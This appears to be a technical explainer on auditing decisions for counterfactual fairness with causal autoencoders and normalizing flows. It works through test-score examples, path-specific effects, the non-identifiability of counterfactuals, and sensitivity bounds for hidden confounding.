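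Karimi and colleagues call the results "pseudo-counterfactuals" because the true equations may not be identifiable from the data and the encoder only approximates the posterior. As an alternative, they draw each code from the prior, but the resulting samples describe everyone who shares the person's unaffected features, a group too broad for an individual audit.

They tested the advice on simulated loan data with seven variables. For one of the classifiers, advice based on the encoder's codes worked for every applicant, while advice based on linear equations worked for only 19%. This is indirect evidence about the counterfactuals, because the autoencoders' advice included a safety margin and the linear model's advice did not, so the autoencoders' advice could succeed even when the predicted features were somewhat wrong.

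Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) also give each variable its own learned equation and independent background term in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*. Their equations can be autoencoders or normalizing flows (neural networks that run in both directions). Models of this family are called deep structural causal models, after the paper's title. In *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024) review how well such models answer counterfactual questions from observational data when the causal structure is known.

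Separate models can pass errors from parent to child. Suppose each decoder reproduces only 80% of its parent's effect. The applicant's schooling then rises by 1.6 years instead of 2, and each extra year adds 2.4 points instead of 3. Her counterfactual score is 67.8, so she fails and the audit misses the unfairness. On a path of four arrows, only 41% of the effect would remain. Each decoder is also trained on real parent values but receives generated ones during an audit, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

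### How VACA works

*VACA* (Sanchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2021) is designed to avoid this build-up of errors by training one encoder and one decoder on the whole record. The user supplies the graph, and the method assumes that no hidden factor affects two features at once. Every feature has its own latent variable, which should contain only what the feature's parents do not explain.

The graph enters both networks as an adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros. Call it G, since A already stands for the sensitive attribute. An entry is 1 if the column's variable is a parent of the row's variable, or if the two are the same. For the schooling example, G is

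| | A | S | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The encoder and decoder are graph neural networks. In each layer, every variable receives a message from each of its parents, combines these messages (for example, by adding them) and updates its value. The zeros in G block all other messages. Each arrow can have its own message function, so the effect of group on schooling can have a different form from the effect of schooling on the score.

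Information crosses one arrow per layer, so the decoder must be deep enough to cover the longest path in the graph. In a decoder with no hidden layers, the score would receive messages only from the codes for schooling and for the score itself, so changing the applicant's group would raise her schooling to 14 years but leave her score at 64. With one hidden layer, the code for A reaches schooling in the first layer and the score in the second. A decoder with N hidden layers has N + 1 layers in all, so N must be at least γ − 1, where γ is the length of the longest directed path.

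The longest path matters even when a shorter one exists. If A also affected the score directly, a decoder with no hidden layers could learn the total effect by attributing it all to the direct arrow. But if the auditor then held schooling fixed to block the path through it, that path's share of the effect would remain.

The encoder, by contrast, must have no hidden layers. The score's background term is U₂ = (X − 24 − 3S)/8, which depends only on the score and its parent, schooling. Without hidden layers, the encoder computes each variable's code from only that variable and its parents, though the message functions can themselves be complex networks. A hidden layer would let information about A reach the score's code through schooling.

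This limits leakage but does not rule it out. The encoder needs A to compute the code for schooling, because U₁ = (S − 12 + 2A)/2. Only the ELBO's weak penalty discourages the encoder from leaving information about A in that code.

To intervene on a variable, VACA deletes the arrows leading into it, so that its causes no longer affect it. A counterfactual then takes two passes through the encoder:

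1. Encode the real record, with A = 1, 12 years of schooling and 64 points. Keep the codes for schooling and the score, which would ideally be 1 and 0.5.
2. Set A = 0, delete any arrows into A, and encode again. Keep only the code for A.
3. Decode the three codes together. The first layer can compute 14 years of schooling from the codes for A and S, and the second can compute 70 points from that schooling and the score's code.

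In symbols, with G′ for the matrix after the intervention and z_r for the codes of all the variables except A,

P(X_{A←a′} = x′ | x, a) ≈ ∫∫ p(x′ | z_r, z_A, G′) q(z_A | a′, G′) q(z_r | x, a, G) dz_A dz_r.

The code for schooling must come from the first pass because encoding schooling with the changed A would reduce the audit to an attribute flip, as it would with the conditional autoencoder.

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues checked the depth rule on a simulated chain of three variables, using the MMD to compare the true and generated distributions after interventions. The MMD, multiplied by 100, was 17.2 with no hidden layers in the decoder, 10.4 with one and 6.6 with two. The rule requires only one hidden layer here, so it gives the minimum depth rather than the best. But graph neural networks tend to perform worse as they get deeper, which Sanchez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge as a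 limitation for long causal paths.

### Errors against MultiCVAE and CAREFL

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues compared VACA with two other generators, MultiCVAE and CAREFL, on simulated data with known counterfactuals. MultiCVAE is their version of Karimi and colleagues' separate autoencoders. CAREFL, from Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues' *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020), uses a normalizing flow to turn a record into background values. The flow can run backwards to recover the record exactly, so abduction needs no approximation. But CAREFL uses only the causal order of the variables. That order places group before schooling and schooling before the score, but doesn't show that group has no direct arrow to the score.

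The table gives the mean squared error of the counterfactuals, multiplied by 100.

| Simulated data | MultiCVAE | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes of one effect, linear | 87.41 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
| Two causes of one effect, non-linear | 82.32 | 6.93 | 5.01 |
| Chain of three with an added direct arrow, non-linear | 52.34 | 9.38 | 13.24 |
| Five variables, linear | 54.72 | 6.94 | 12.83 |
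| Loan, seven variables | 40.98 | 11.15 | 10.30 |
| Adult, eleven variables | 39.96 | 1.23 | 5.33 |

MultiCVAE did far worse than the others. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues suggest that training each variable separately amplifies errors in its descendants. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MultiCVAE's errors were largest in the graph with two causes of one effect, where every path is a single arrow. Tuning had also produced a very small MultiCVAE for that graph, with 553 parameters, compared with 5,600 for VACA on the linear version.

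CAREFL had a smaller error than VACA in four of the six rows, and on the synthetic Adult data its error was less than a quarter of VACA's. On the loan data, the difference was smaller than the variation between CAREFL's training runs. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues attribute CAREFL's accuracy to its exact abduction.

VACA reproduced whole populations better than CAREFL. After interventions on the synthetic Adult data, the MMD between the true and generated distributions was 12.7 for VACA and 34.3 for CAREFL. CAREFL had lower counterfactual errors, which matter more for an audit of individual decisions. Those errors are averaged over changes to every variable that has descendants, so they do not show how well either method handles a change of sex or race.

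### VACA's audit of credit decisions

Sanchez-Martin and colleagues then audited classifiers trained on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 690 of them men. The classifiers predicted whether an applicant was a good credit risk, and sex was the sensitive attribute. The causal graph came from Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). It has one node for sex, one for age, one for credit amount and repayment history, and one for checking account, savings and housing. Features share a node and a latent variable when nobody knows how they affect one another or when a hidden factor may affect them.

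For each applicant, VACA generated a counterfactual of the other sex. Unfairness is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities of good credit for the real applicant and the counterfactual. The F1 score combines the share of predicted good risks that were good with the share of good risks that the classifier found. The results below are for a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

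| Inputs to the classifier | Unfairness | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 14.01 | 71.67 |
| All features except sex | 13.27 | 69.49 |
| Only features that sex does not influence | 0.14 | 59.50 |
| VACA's latent codes, except the one for sex | 0.51 | 70.79 |

Leaving out sex reduced unfairness by only about 5%. The order was the same with logistic regression, where unfairness was 18.30 with all features, 17.65 without sex and 0.16 with only the features that sex does not influence.

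The classifier that uses only features unaffected by sex has a true unfairness of zero under this graph, because changing sex cannot change any of its inputs. The measured 0.14 must therefore be generator error, since the generator does not reproduce those features perfectly. This error could be larger for the full classifier, which uses more generated features.

Nobody knows the real applicants' counterfactuals, so Sanchez-Martin and colleagues could check only the ranking of the classifiers, which matched the prediction of Kusner and colleagues' theory. This test is easy to pass, because a generator that halved every effect of sex would probably rank the classifiers in the same order while reporting about half the unfairness. No path in this graph is longer than one arrow, so the audit also did not test whether VACA can follow an effect through several features.

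Judging by the F1 scores, a classifier appears to lose little performance when it uses VACA's codes, but the scores used for comparison are low. Since 70% of the applicants are good risks, approving everyone would give an F1 score of about 82, higher than any score in the table. The classifiers were trained with extra weight on bad risks, the smaller group, so they were not optimized for F1.

### Changing some routes and not others

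An auditor may consider one effect of A legitimate and another discriminatory. Suppose the disadvantaged group gets one year less schooling on average and also loses three points directly, because of how the examiners word the test:

S = 12 − A + 2U₁
X = 24 + 3S − 3A + 8U₂

The total effect is still six points. For the applicant with 12 years of schooling and 64 points, abduction now gives U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.875. Her counterfactual depends on where the auditor changes A:

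| Where A changes from 1 to 0 | Schooling | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equations | 13 | 70 | Pass |
| Only the score equation | 12 | 67 | Fail |
| Only the schooling equation | 13 | 67 | Fail |

An ordinary counterfactual audit finds that the applicant's rejection depends on her group. An audit limited to the effect of the test's wording does not, because she would still have failed if the wording had been corrected. The causal graph supports both calculations, but the auditor has to decide which one answers the question being audited.

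Chiappa calls the corresponding criterion path-specific counterfactual fairness. A decision satisfies it if the person would have received the same decision had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. For a single intermediate feature M, where the direct effect is unfair and the effect through M is fair, *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) gives the condition as an equality of averages. In the notation used here, it is

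E[Ŷ_{A←a′, M←M_a}(U) | X = x, A = a] = E[Ŷ_{A←a, M←M_a}(U) | X = x, A = a].

M_a is the value M takes under the person's actual group, so both sides keep her schooling at 12 years.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a more general definition, which holds fixed every feature that is not on an unfair path. This works when the direct effect is the unfair one, because schooling is then off the unfair path and stays at 12 years. It fails when the path through schooling is unfair and the direct path is fair. Schooling and the score are then both on the unfair path, so the definition holds neither fixed, and the applicant's score rises to 70 instead of 67. To avoid this, the auditor should specify which arrows carry the changed value of A rather than which features may change.

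To apply the criterion, Chiappa infers a latent code for each feature from the person's record, then regenerates the features that A influences along unfair pathways, using the changed value of A on those pathways only. An MMD penalty discourages the codes from containing information about A. The decision system then uses the corrected features, which keep the information that reached them along fair pathways. A system restricted to features that A does not influence would lose that information, as the credit classifier with an F1 score of 59.50 did.

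Separate decoders suit this calculation because each takes A as its own input, so the auditor can give A = 1 to the schooling decoder and A = 0 to the score decoder.

Hidden confounders cause more trouble here than in an ordinary audit. Suppose wealth affects both schooling and test scores, so that U₁ and U₂ have a correlation of 0.25. A model that assumes they are independent attributes part of wealth's effect to schooling, and learns

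X = 12 + 4S − 2A + error.

The total effect of group is still six points, and the applicant's full counterfactual is still 70. But the model now assigns four points to schooling and two to the direct effect, when each should get three. Such an error could reverse a path-specific finding without affecting an audit of the total effect.

Helwegen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, propose FairTrade to deal with this problem. They point out that Chiappa's method, as proposed, does not allow for unobserved confounders because each observed variable has its own latent space. FairTrade uses CEVAE's approach of inferring hidden confounders as latent variables, and applies it to both counterfactual fairness and its path-specific form. As with CEVAE, the main difficulty is that the inferred variable may not match the real confounder.

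Helwegen and colleagues also warn that fairness restrictions can interfere with causal inference. A model might "work around" a restriction on one path by overestimating the effect along another. In an audit, this would move an effect from a forbidden path to a permitted one and make the decision look fairer than it is.

### Causal normalizing flows

CAREFL's results suggested that exact abduction was useful, but CAREFL could not use the whole graph. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) combined exact abduction with the whole graph. Sánchez-Martín and Valera had also worked on VACA.

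Their flow is a function T that turns a record x into background values u = T(x), where each value depends only on one variable and its parents. Training directly maximizes

log p(x) = log p(T(x)) + log |det ∇T(x)|,

where the last term accounts for how much T stretches or compresses the data around x. There is no ELBO and no approximate posterior.

To generate a counterfactual, the auditor computes u from the real record, changes A, recomputes only the background value for A, and runs T backwards. In the first schooling example, the background values 1 and 0.5 stay the same, and the reverse calculation gives 14 years and then 70 points. Because the reverse calculation computes the variables in causal order, one layer is enough for a path of any length, whereas VACA's decoder needs another layer for each arrow on the longest path.

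Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow with CAREFL and VACA on twelve simulated datasets, and VACA had the largest counterfactual error on all of them. The table gives the root mean squared error for four of these datasets. The datasets have different scales, so its figures can be compared only within a row.

| Simulated data | Causal flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three, linear | 0.04 | 0.20 | 4.98 |
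| Chain of five, linear | 0.08 | 0.46 | 6.06 |
| Chain of three with an added direct arrow, non-linear | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| Nine variables, non-linear | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

VACA's error is 10 to 25 times CAREFL's in these rows, whereas the two were usually much closer in VACA's own experiments. The new simulations use different equations, which may partly explain the wider gap. Biased tuning seems a less likely explanation, since two of VACA's creators took part and all three methods had the same tuning budget. VACA also took about 55 times as long to train as the causal flow on the non-linear data with three variables.

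Javaloy and colleagues also show that deleting arrows can give the wrong answer even when VACA has learned the data perfectly. Their example has three variables:

x₁ = u₁
x₂ = x₁²u₂
x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂/x₁ + x₂/x₁² + u₃

A two-layer decoder can reproduce these equations exactly by computing u₁u₂ in its hidden layer. If the user then sets x₂ to a value α, the correct result is x₃ = 2x₁ + α/x₁ + α/x₁² + u₃, but VACA's method of deleting the arrows gives 2x₁ + 2α + u₃. With x₁ = 2, α = 4 and u₃ = 0, the correct value is 7 and VACA's is 12. The error occurs because the hidden layer had stored a quantity that depended on x₁, and the intervention overwrote it with α.

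This problem can arise when the auditor holds an intermediate feature, such as schooling, fixed to block a route. It does not arise when the auditor changes a sensitive attribute that has no causes in the graph, because there are no arrows into it to delete.

Javaloy and colleagues repeated the German Credit audit with their flow and found the same ranking. The classifier that used every feature was the least fair, followed by the one that left out sex. Their unfairness scores are not comparable with VACA's because Javaloy and colleagues averaged signed rather than absolute differences between the two predictions. Opposite effects on different applicants cancel out in a signed average, the weakness of average effects that Kusner and colleagues pointed out.

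The flow also assumes that each feature, together with its parents, determines a single background value. This assumption fails for categorical features, because many different background values can lead to the same occupation. Javaloy and colleagues number the categories and add random noise between 0 and 1, which turns each category into a range of continuous values. The numbering puts the categories in an order. If the auditor numbers nurses 3 and managers 4, a small change in the continuous value can turn a nurse into a manager, while another numbering might turn the same nurse into a driver.

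## Why observed data do not determine the counterfactual

Two models can fit every observed test score equally well and still disagree about what an applicant would have scored in the other group. The first model is the one used so far:

X = 60 − 6A + 10U.

The second reverses the effect of the background term when A = 1:

X = 60 − 6A + 10(1 − 2A)U.

In both models, U is standard normal and independent of A. The equations are identical for applicants with A = 0. For those with A = 1, the first model gives a score of 54 + 10U and the second gives 54 − 10U. Because a standard normal variable is symmetric around zero, both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 10, so no sample of scores, however large, can distinguish the two models.

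The applicant with A = 1 and 64 points has U = 1 in the first model and U = −1 in the second. With A = 0, she would have scored 70 under the first model and 50 under the second. The pass mark is 68, so an auditor using the first model would conclude that her rejection depended on her group, while an auditor using the second would conclude that she would have failed anyway.

Even if someone could assign A at random, the experiment would not show which model is correct, because the scores in each group would have the same distribution under both models. The models differ in which score in one group corresponds to which score in the other, and nobody ever observes the same person in both groups.

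The second model implies that whatever raises scores in one group lowers them in the other. That is hard to believe about preparation for a written test. It is easier to believe about interview ratings, if interviewers reward assertiveness in men and penalize it in women. Less extreme alternatives also exist. In Silva's example, each person has two background values, one for each group, and their correlation can take any value without changing the observed scores:

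| Correlation | Applicant's score if A = 0 | Her chance of passing | Share of her group who failed but would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first model) | 70 | 100% | 13% |
| 0.5 | Centred on 65, s.d. 8.7 | 36% | 17% |
| 0 | Centred on 60, s.d. 10 | 21% | 19% |
| −1 (second model) | 50 | 0% | 21% |

A quantity is identifiable if the assumptions and the observed distribution together determine a single value for it. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021), which studies algorithms that learn by trial which option to offer each person, states that a person's expected outcome under another value of the sensitive attribute is not identifiable from the causal graph and the data if the person's record includes descendants of that attribute. Nearly every record in a fairness audit includes such descendants.

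A correct graph therefore does not determine the counterfactual. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, assume a correct graph and no hidden confounders, and still construct two models that produce the same observed data. For someone with an outcome of −0.2, one model gives a counterfactual of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

### Rotating the latent vector

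An autoencoder with several latent variables has many more ways to go wrong. If Z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, rotating it does not change its distribution. Take a decoder f(Z, A) that fits the data and define another by

f′(Z, 0) = f(Z, 0) and f′(Z, 1) = f(RZ, 1),

where R is any rotation. Both decoders produce the same distribution of records in each group, but they usually give different counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use this construction to prove that counterfactuals are not identifiable in general when the background has more than one dimension, and they name variational autoencoders among the models affected.

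In the first schooling example (S = 12 − 2A + 2U₁ and X = 24 + 3S + 8U₂), the applicant has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0.5, and her counterfactual is 14 years of schooling and a score of 70. Suppose the decoder rotates the latent vector by 90 degrees when A = 1, so that U₁ = −Z₂ and U₂ = Z₁. Her code becomes (0.5, −1), which decodes with A = 0 to 13 years and a score of 55. Other rotations give her counterfactual scores from about 49 to 71.

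The latent vector is independent of A under every rotation, so neither an MMD penalty nor an adversary can select the right one. The ELBO does not help here either, because a 90-degree rotation only swaps the two coordinates and changes one sign, and an ordinary encoder can adapt to that without lowering the ELBO.

Generators such as VACA use a separate code for each feature to keep U₁ and U₂ from mixing, but either term can still change sign. If only U₁ changes sign when A = 1, the applicant's counterfactual is 10 years of schooling and 58 points.

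When a network shares most of its weights between groups, training may tend to produce similar functions for both. That could help explain why Majumdar's autoencoder came close to the true counterfactuals in simulations. But an auditor cannot tell from how well the model fits the observed data whether any such tendency led to the right model.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to measure how ambiguous the counterfactuals are. An auditor trains one generator as usual, then trains a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first's. In a simulation of how thickness affects brightness in an image, the fit worsened as soon as the counterfactuals began to differ. That result depends on the form of model they chose, since a model that could reverse the background variable at some thicknesses could have produced different counterfactuals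 without fitting any worse.

In another simulation, with a two-dimensional background, the second generator still fit well until the mean squared disagreement was about as large as the mean squared change caused by the interventions. A generator that left every record unchanged would have had an error of the same size. The true ambiguity may be greater, because training can fail to find the model that disagrees most.

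### Quantile matching

The answer becomes unique under stronger assumptions. Suppose X = f(A, U), where U is a single continuous variable independent of A, and f is continuous and strictly increasing in U for every group. Let F_a(x) be the share of group a with a score of x or less. For a person in group a with background u and score x = f(a, u),

F_a(x) = P(f(a, U) ≤ f(a, u) | A = a) = P(U ≤ u | A = a) = P(U ≤ u).

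The second step holds because the mechanism is increasing, so one person in a group scores lower than another exactly when her background value is lower. The third holds because U and A are independent. Together, these steps show that a person's rank within her group equals the rank of her background value in the whole population.

The same argument applies to her counterfactual score x′ in group a′, so F_{a′}(x′) = P(U ≤ u) as well. Setting the two ranks equal gives

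x′ = F_{a′}⁻¹(F_a(x)).

Every term on the right-hand side of the formula can be estimated from the records. The applicant's score of 64 is one standard deviation above her group's mean of 54, which puts her at the 84th percentile. The 84th percentile of the other group is 70, so the formula gives the same answer as the first model.

The formula also holds if f decreases with U in every group. It fails for the second test-score model, where f increases with U in one group and decreases in the other. In models with an additive background term, X = g(A) + U, f increases with U in every group.

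Matching people by rank produces an increasing mechanism that perfectly fits any two continuous distributions of scores, so a good fit is not evidence that the true mechanism is increasing. The auditor has to justify that assumption from knowledge of how the scores arise. The assumption implies that if everyone in the disadvantaged group had belonged to the other group, their ranking would have stayed the same. This would be false if only some of them had attended schools that discriminated against them, because those people would have gained more from the change.

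### One-to-one mechanisms

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study a broader class of mechanisms. A mechanism is bijective, or one-to-one, if within each group every background value produces a different feature value and every feature value comes from exactly one background value. Two such mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when a single invertible function g converts the background values of one into those of the other:

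f₁⁻¹(a, x) = g(f₂⁻¹(a, x)) for every a and x.

The function g must be the same in every group. Both test-score models are one-to-one, but converting between them requires g(u) = u when A = 0 and g(u) = −u when A = 1. So a one-to-one mechanism and an independent background are not enough to determine the counterfactual. For a single background variable, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also require the mechanism to be either increasing in every group or decreasing in every group.

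They also prove a result that holds without this requirement and allows several background variables. It assumes there is a recorded variable W such that A and U are independent among people with the same W. The distribution of U must also vary enough with W.

Suppose region affects applicants' scores only through their backgrounds. In both groups, U averages 0.5 in the north and −0.5 in the south. Under the first test-score model, applicants with A = 1 average 59 points in the north and 49 in the south. Under the second, these averages are reversed, so the auditor can use the school's records to tell the two models apart. The auditor no longer has to assume that the mechanism is increasing, but must assume that region is related to background in the same way in both groups.

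To test the method, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues gave a model one point on an ellipse and its angle, and had it generate the rest of the ellipse. Its average error was 1%, compared with more than 6,500% for two models that did not use the causal structure.

Another of their results uses an instrument, which must influence A, be unrelated to the background, and affect X only through A. It is hard to think of one for race or sex.

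Categorical features rarely fit these conditions. If 30% of men and 20% of women are managers, a one-to-one mechanism would need a background variable with two values, with probabilities of 30% and 70% for men but 20% and 80% for women. This variable would then depend on sex, which violates the independence assumption.

### Several background variables

"Increasing" has no obvious meaning when a mechanism turns one vector into another. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace it with a condition from optimal transport. For each group, the mechanism must be the map that turns the background distribution into the group's feature distribution with the smallest average squared distance moved. A theorem by Brenier shows that this map is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. It satisfies

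⟨f(a, u₁) − f(a, u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets denote the inner product of two vectors. With one variable, this means that f never decreases. With several, the condition excludes the rotated decoders, because adding a rotation generally produces a map that is no longer optimal.

The result assumes that U is independent of A and has as many dimensions as X, and that U and X have smooth enough distributions on bounded, convex regions. Categorical variables do not meet this last condition, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little continuous noise to the data.

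The method pairs random background vectors with real records in small batches. All the records in a batch must have the same value of A, because otherwise the pairing makes the background depend on A, which reintroduces leakage.

On a version of the ellipse task with randomly assigned angles, their method had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 607% for an earlier model. An ordinary flow of the same type, trained without the optimal transport pairing, had an error of 2.3%, so most of the improvement on this task did not depend on the pairing.

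The optimal transport answer also depends partly on the choice of units, which is a convention. Suppose two test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and their correlation is 0.8 when A = 1 and 0 when A = 0. With a standard normal background, a person with A = 1 and scores of 1 and 0 has a counterfactual of 1.49 and −0.75. If the auditor multiplies the second score by 10 before the calculation and divides it by 10 afterwards, the counterfactual becomes 1.66 and −0.13, because rescaling changes which map moves the scores the shortest distance. The theorem gives one answer for each choice of scale, so an auditor needs some reason to believe that the chosen scale reflects how the scores arose.

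In *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du (2026) allow a background term's effect to change direction with circumstances. Their motivation is robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on the point of contact. In their triangular models, each variable depends only on earlier variables and its own background term, and the mechanism is one-to-one once the earlier variables are fixed.

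They also require that, for any two models that fit the data equally well, the function that converts one model's background values into the other's does not depend on the earlier variables. They prove that all such models then give the same counterfactuals. They also show that the one-to-one condition is not enough by itself, using a pair of models that differ by the same kind of sign change as the two test-score models.

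The added condition is very close to the desired conclusion. It implies that the two test-score models cannot both be possible, but does not determine which one to discard. In simulations where the direction changed at a threshold, Tan and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.73 for a method that assumed an increasing mechanism. When the background is symmetric, as in the test scores, the observed data contain no information about the direction, so any success must come from the method's built-in preferences or from other information.

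### What a standard autoencoder satisfies

A standard conditional autoencoder has a vector of latent variables and a decoder that adds noise. It meets few of the conditions that make a counterfactual unique:

| Condition | Where it is needed | Standard conditional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Background independent of A | Quantile matching and optimal transport | True of the prior, but the codes may leak |
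| One background variable per feature | Quantile matching | No, the features share a latent vector |
| Increasing mechanism | Quantile matching | No, the decoder is unrestricted |
| One-to-one mechanism | All the results above | No, many codes can produce the same record |
| Optimal transport map | Optimal transport | No, training does not require it |

An auditor can design a generator that meets more of the conditions under which observed data determine the counterfactual. For continuous features, the causal normalizing flows of Javaloy and colleagues give each feature its own background term and use increasing functions. Quantile matching then applies to one feature at a time, in causal order. The auditor still has to defend the graph, the increasing mechanisms and the absence of hidden confounders.

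The auditor must also decide whether a counterfactual should keep the person's decoder noise or draw it again. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* draws it again, on the grounds that noise represents outside disturbances, such as a neighbour distracting a student from homework. Under this definition of a counterfactual, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same ability, V.

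This removes the need to recover the noise, but the auditor must still recover V. The paper assumes that a known function computes V from the record and the sensitive attribute. For the test scores in the disadvantaged group, that function could be (X − 54)/10 or its negative. Choosing between them is the same problem the auditor started with.

Proofs about causal autoencoders often assume what is hard to establish. The proof for DCEVAE, for example, assumes that the model recovers the true joint distribution. Pfohl and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their hospital model, even under the assumptions of the earlier proofs. They conclude that without identification, a fairness criterion evaluated with a learned generator, including Kusner and colleagues' original criterion, is "only well-defined in the context of the generative model".

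### Why identifiable autoencoders do not solve the problem

Some autoencoders do have latent variables that the data largely determine. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, first show that every autoencoder with a single fixed prior is unidentifiable, with rotation as the simplest example. They then let the prior depend on an additional observed variable W, such as the time of a measurement:

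p(X, Z | W) = p(X | Z) p(Z | W).

Given W, the latent variables must be independent of one another, and their distributions must come from a standard family whose parameters change with W. Before noise is added, the decoder must map different latent values to different records. With n latent variables and k changing parameters per distribution, W must take at least nk + 1 distinct values, and these must change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Under these conditions, the data determine the latent variables up to a limited set of transformations. In many cases, these transformations only reorder the variables and rescale each one, possibly non-linearly.

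In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 values of W, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three autoencoders with fixed priors failed to recover them.

Using the sensitive attribute A as W conflicts with the audit in two ways. The theorem assumes that the distribution of Z changes with A, but Z can represent background in the audit only if its distribution is the same in every group. The decoder also receives only Z, so if the auditor changed A and kept Z fixed, the decoded record would not change.

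A two-valued attribute would not provide enough variation anyway. Ten latent variables whose means and variances both change require 21 values of W.

A different variable, such as region in the earlier example, could work. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues drew on this research for their result on the case where a recorded variable accounts for the dependence between A and U. But categorical records remain a problem. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem covered discrete observations, then withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

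### Hidden confounding

Quantile matching and the optimal transport result both assume that A and U are independent. A hidden variable that influences both A and X breaks this assumption, and so does selection into the dataset.

Suppose the average background in the disadvantaged group is lower by δ standard deviations, and group membership did not cause this difference. Background then accounts for 10δ points of the six-point gap, so the effect of A is only 6 − 10δ points and the applicant's counterfactual score is 70 − 10δ. If δ exceeds 0.2, this score falls below 68, which would reverse the audit's finding.

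This calculation is a simple sensitivity analysis. It shows how much hidden confounding would be needed to change the result, but it does not estimate how much exists. People who know the setting can judge whether the required amount is plausible.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, analyse a different kind of confounding: correlation between the background terms of two or more features. For example, something unrecorded might affect both a student's undergraduate grades and her entrance score. For models with additive background terms, their procedure is as follows:

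1. Fit a causal model with independent background terms, and train a predictor on those terms. The predictor is counterfactually fair if the model is right.
2. Fit a second model in which the background terms have a chosen correlation, p.
3. Use the second model to generate a counterfactual for each person.
4. Compute background terms for the counterfactuals with the first model, and run the predictor on them.
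5. Average the squared difference between these predictions and the original ones.

Repeating the procedure for different values of p shows how quickly the predictor's apparent fairness declines. With three or more features, the worst case may not have every correlation at its maximum, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for the worst combination by gradient ascent.

They applied the method to the law school data and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as the sensitive attribute in both. The task for the survey data was to predict health from satisfaction with the job, manager and organization. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then levelled off, and rose again near the maximum. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise in the law school data and that numerical instability caused the last.

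In both datasets, unfairness remained below that of ordinary predictors trained with or without race, but the comparison uses two different measures. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the fair predictor's unfairness as the change in its output between a person and a counterfactual. For the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the output was from the fair predictor's on real records.

The results also provide little information about confounding between A and X. In a linear model where A has no causes, correlation between the features' background terms does not change the total effect of A, as the schooling example showed. An audit could therefore appear robust in this analysis but be wrong because the groups have different backgrounds.

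*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden confounders may be present. Its derivation for two groups starts from the identity

P(Y_a) = P(Y | A = a)P(A = a) + P(Y_a | A = a′)P(A = a′),

where Y_a is the outcome if everyone's attribute were a. Suppose half the applicants have A = 0, and 21% of those pass. If the limits on confounding imply that 15% to 25% of all applicants would pass with A = 0, the pass rate for the disadvantaged group would be between 9% and 29%. The range for that group is twice as wide because the other half's pass rate is already known.

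### Reporting bounds instead of one answer

When no defensible assumption makes the counterfactual unique, an auditor can report the range of answers consistent with the data. The first step is to check whether the quantity is identifiable. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a graphical method that represents the actual and hypothetical worlds in one graph, merges the variables that have the same value in both, and uses an algorithm to look for a formula containing only observable probabilities.

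If there is no such formula, bounds are the alternative. Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed them for counterfactual fairness in 2019. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* derives a bound by letting the features influenced by A take whatever values give the lowest or highest expected outcome. Write B for those features and C for the rest of the record. In the simplest case, the bound for a person with C = c is

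min_b E[Ŷ | a′, b, c] ≤ E[Ŷ_{A←a′} | x, a] ≤ max_b E[Ŷ | a′, b, c].

The bound is useless for the applicant with 64 points, because her counterfactual score could take any value and her chance of passing could be anything from 0 to 1. The bound is more informative when the features influenced by A have little effect on the prediction. Suppose a credit model gives a woman a 65% chance of approval, and changing her recorded sex and every feature that sex influences could only produce chances between 60% and 70%. Being a man could then have changed her chance by at most five percentage points, whichever causal model is right.

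*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds on the counterfactual quantity from a causal diagram and the observed data. It represents the hidden causes with variables that have a limited number of values. This adds no assumption, because that number is enough to reproduce both the observed distribution and the counterfactual quantity. The bounds generally widen as the auditor makes fewer assumptions.

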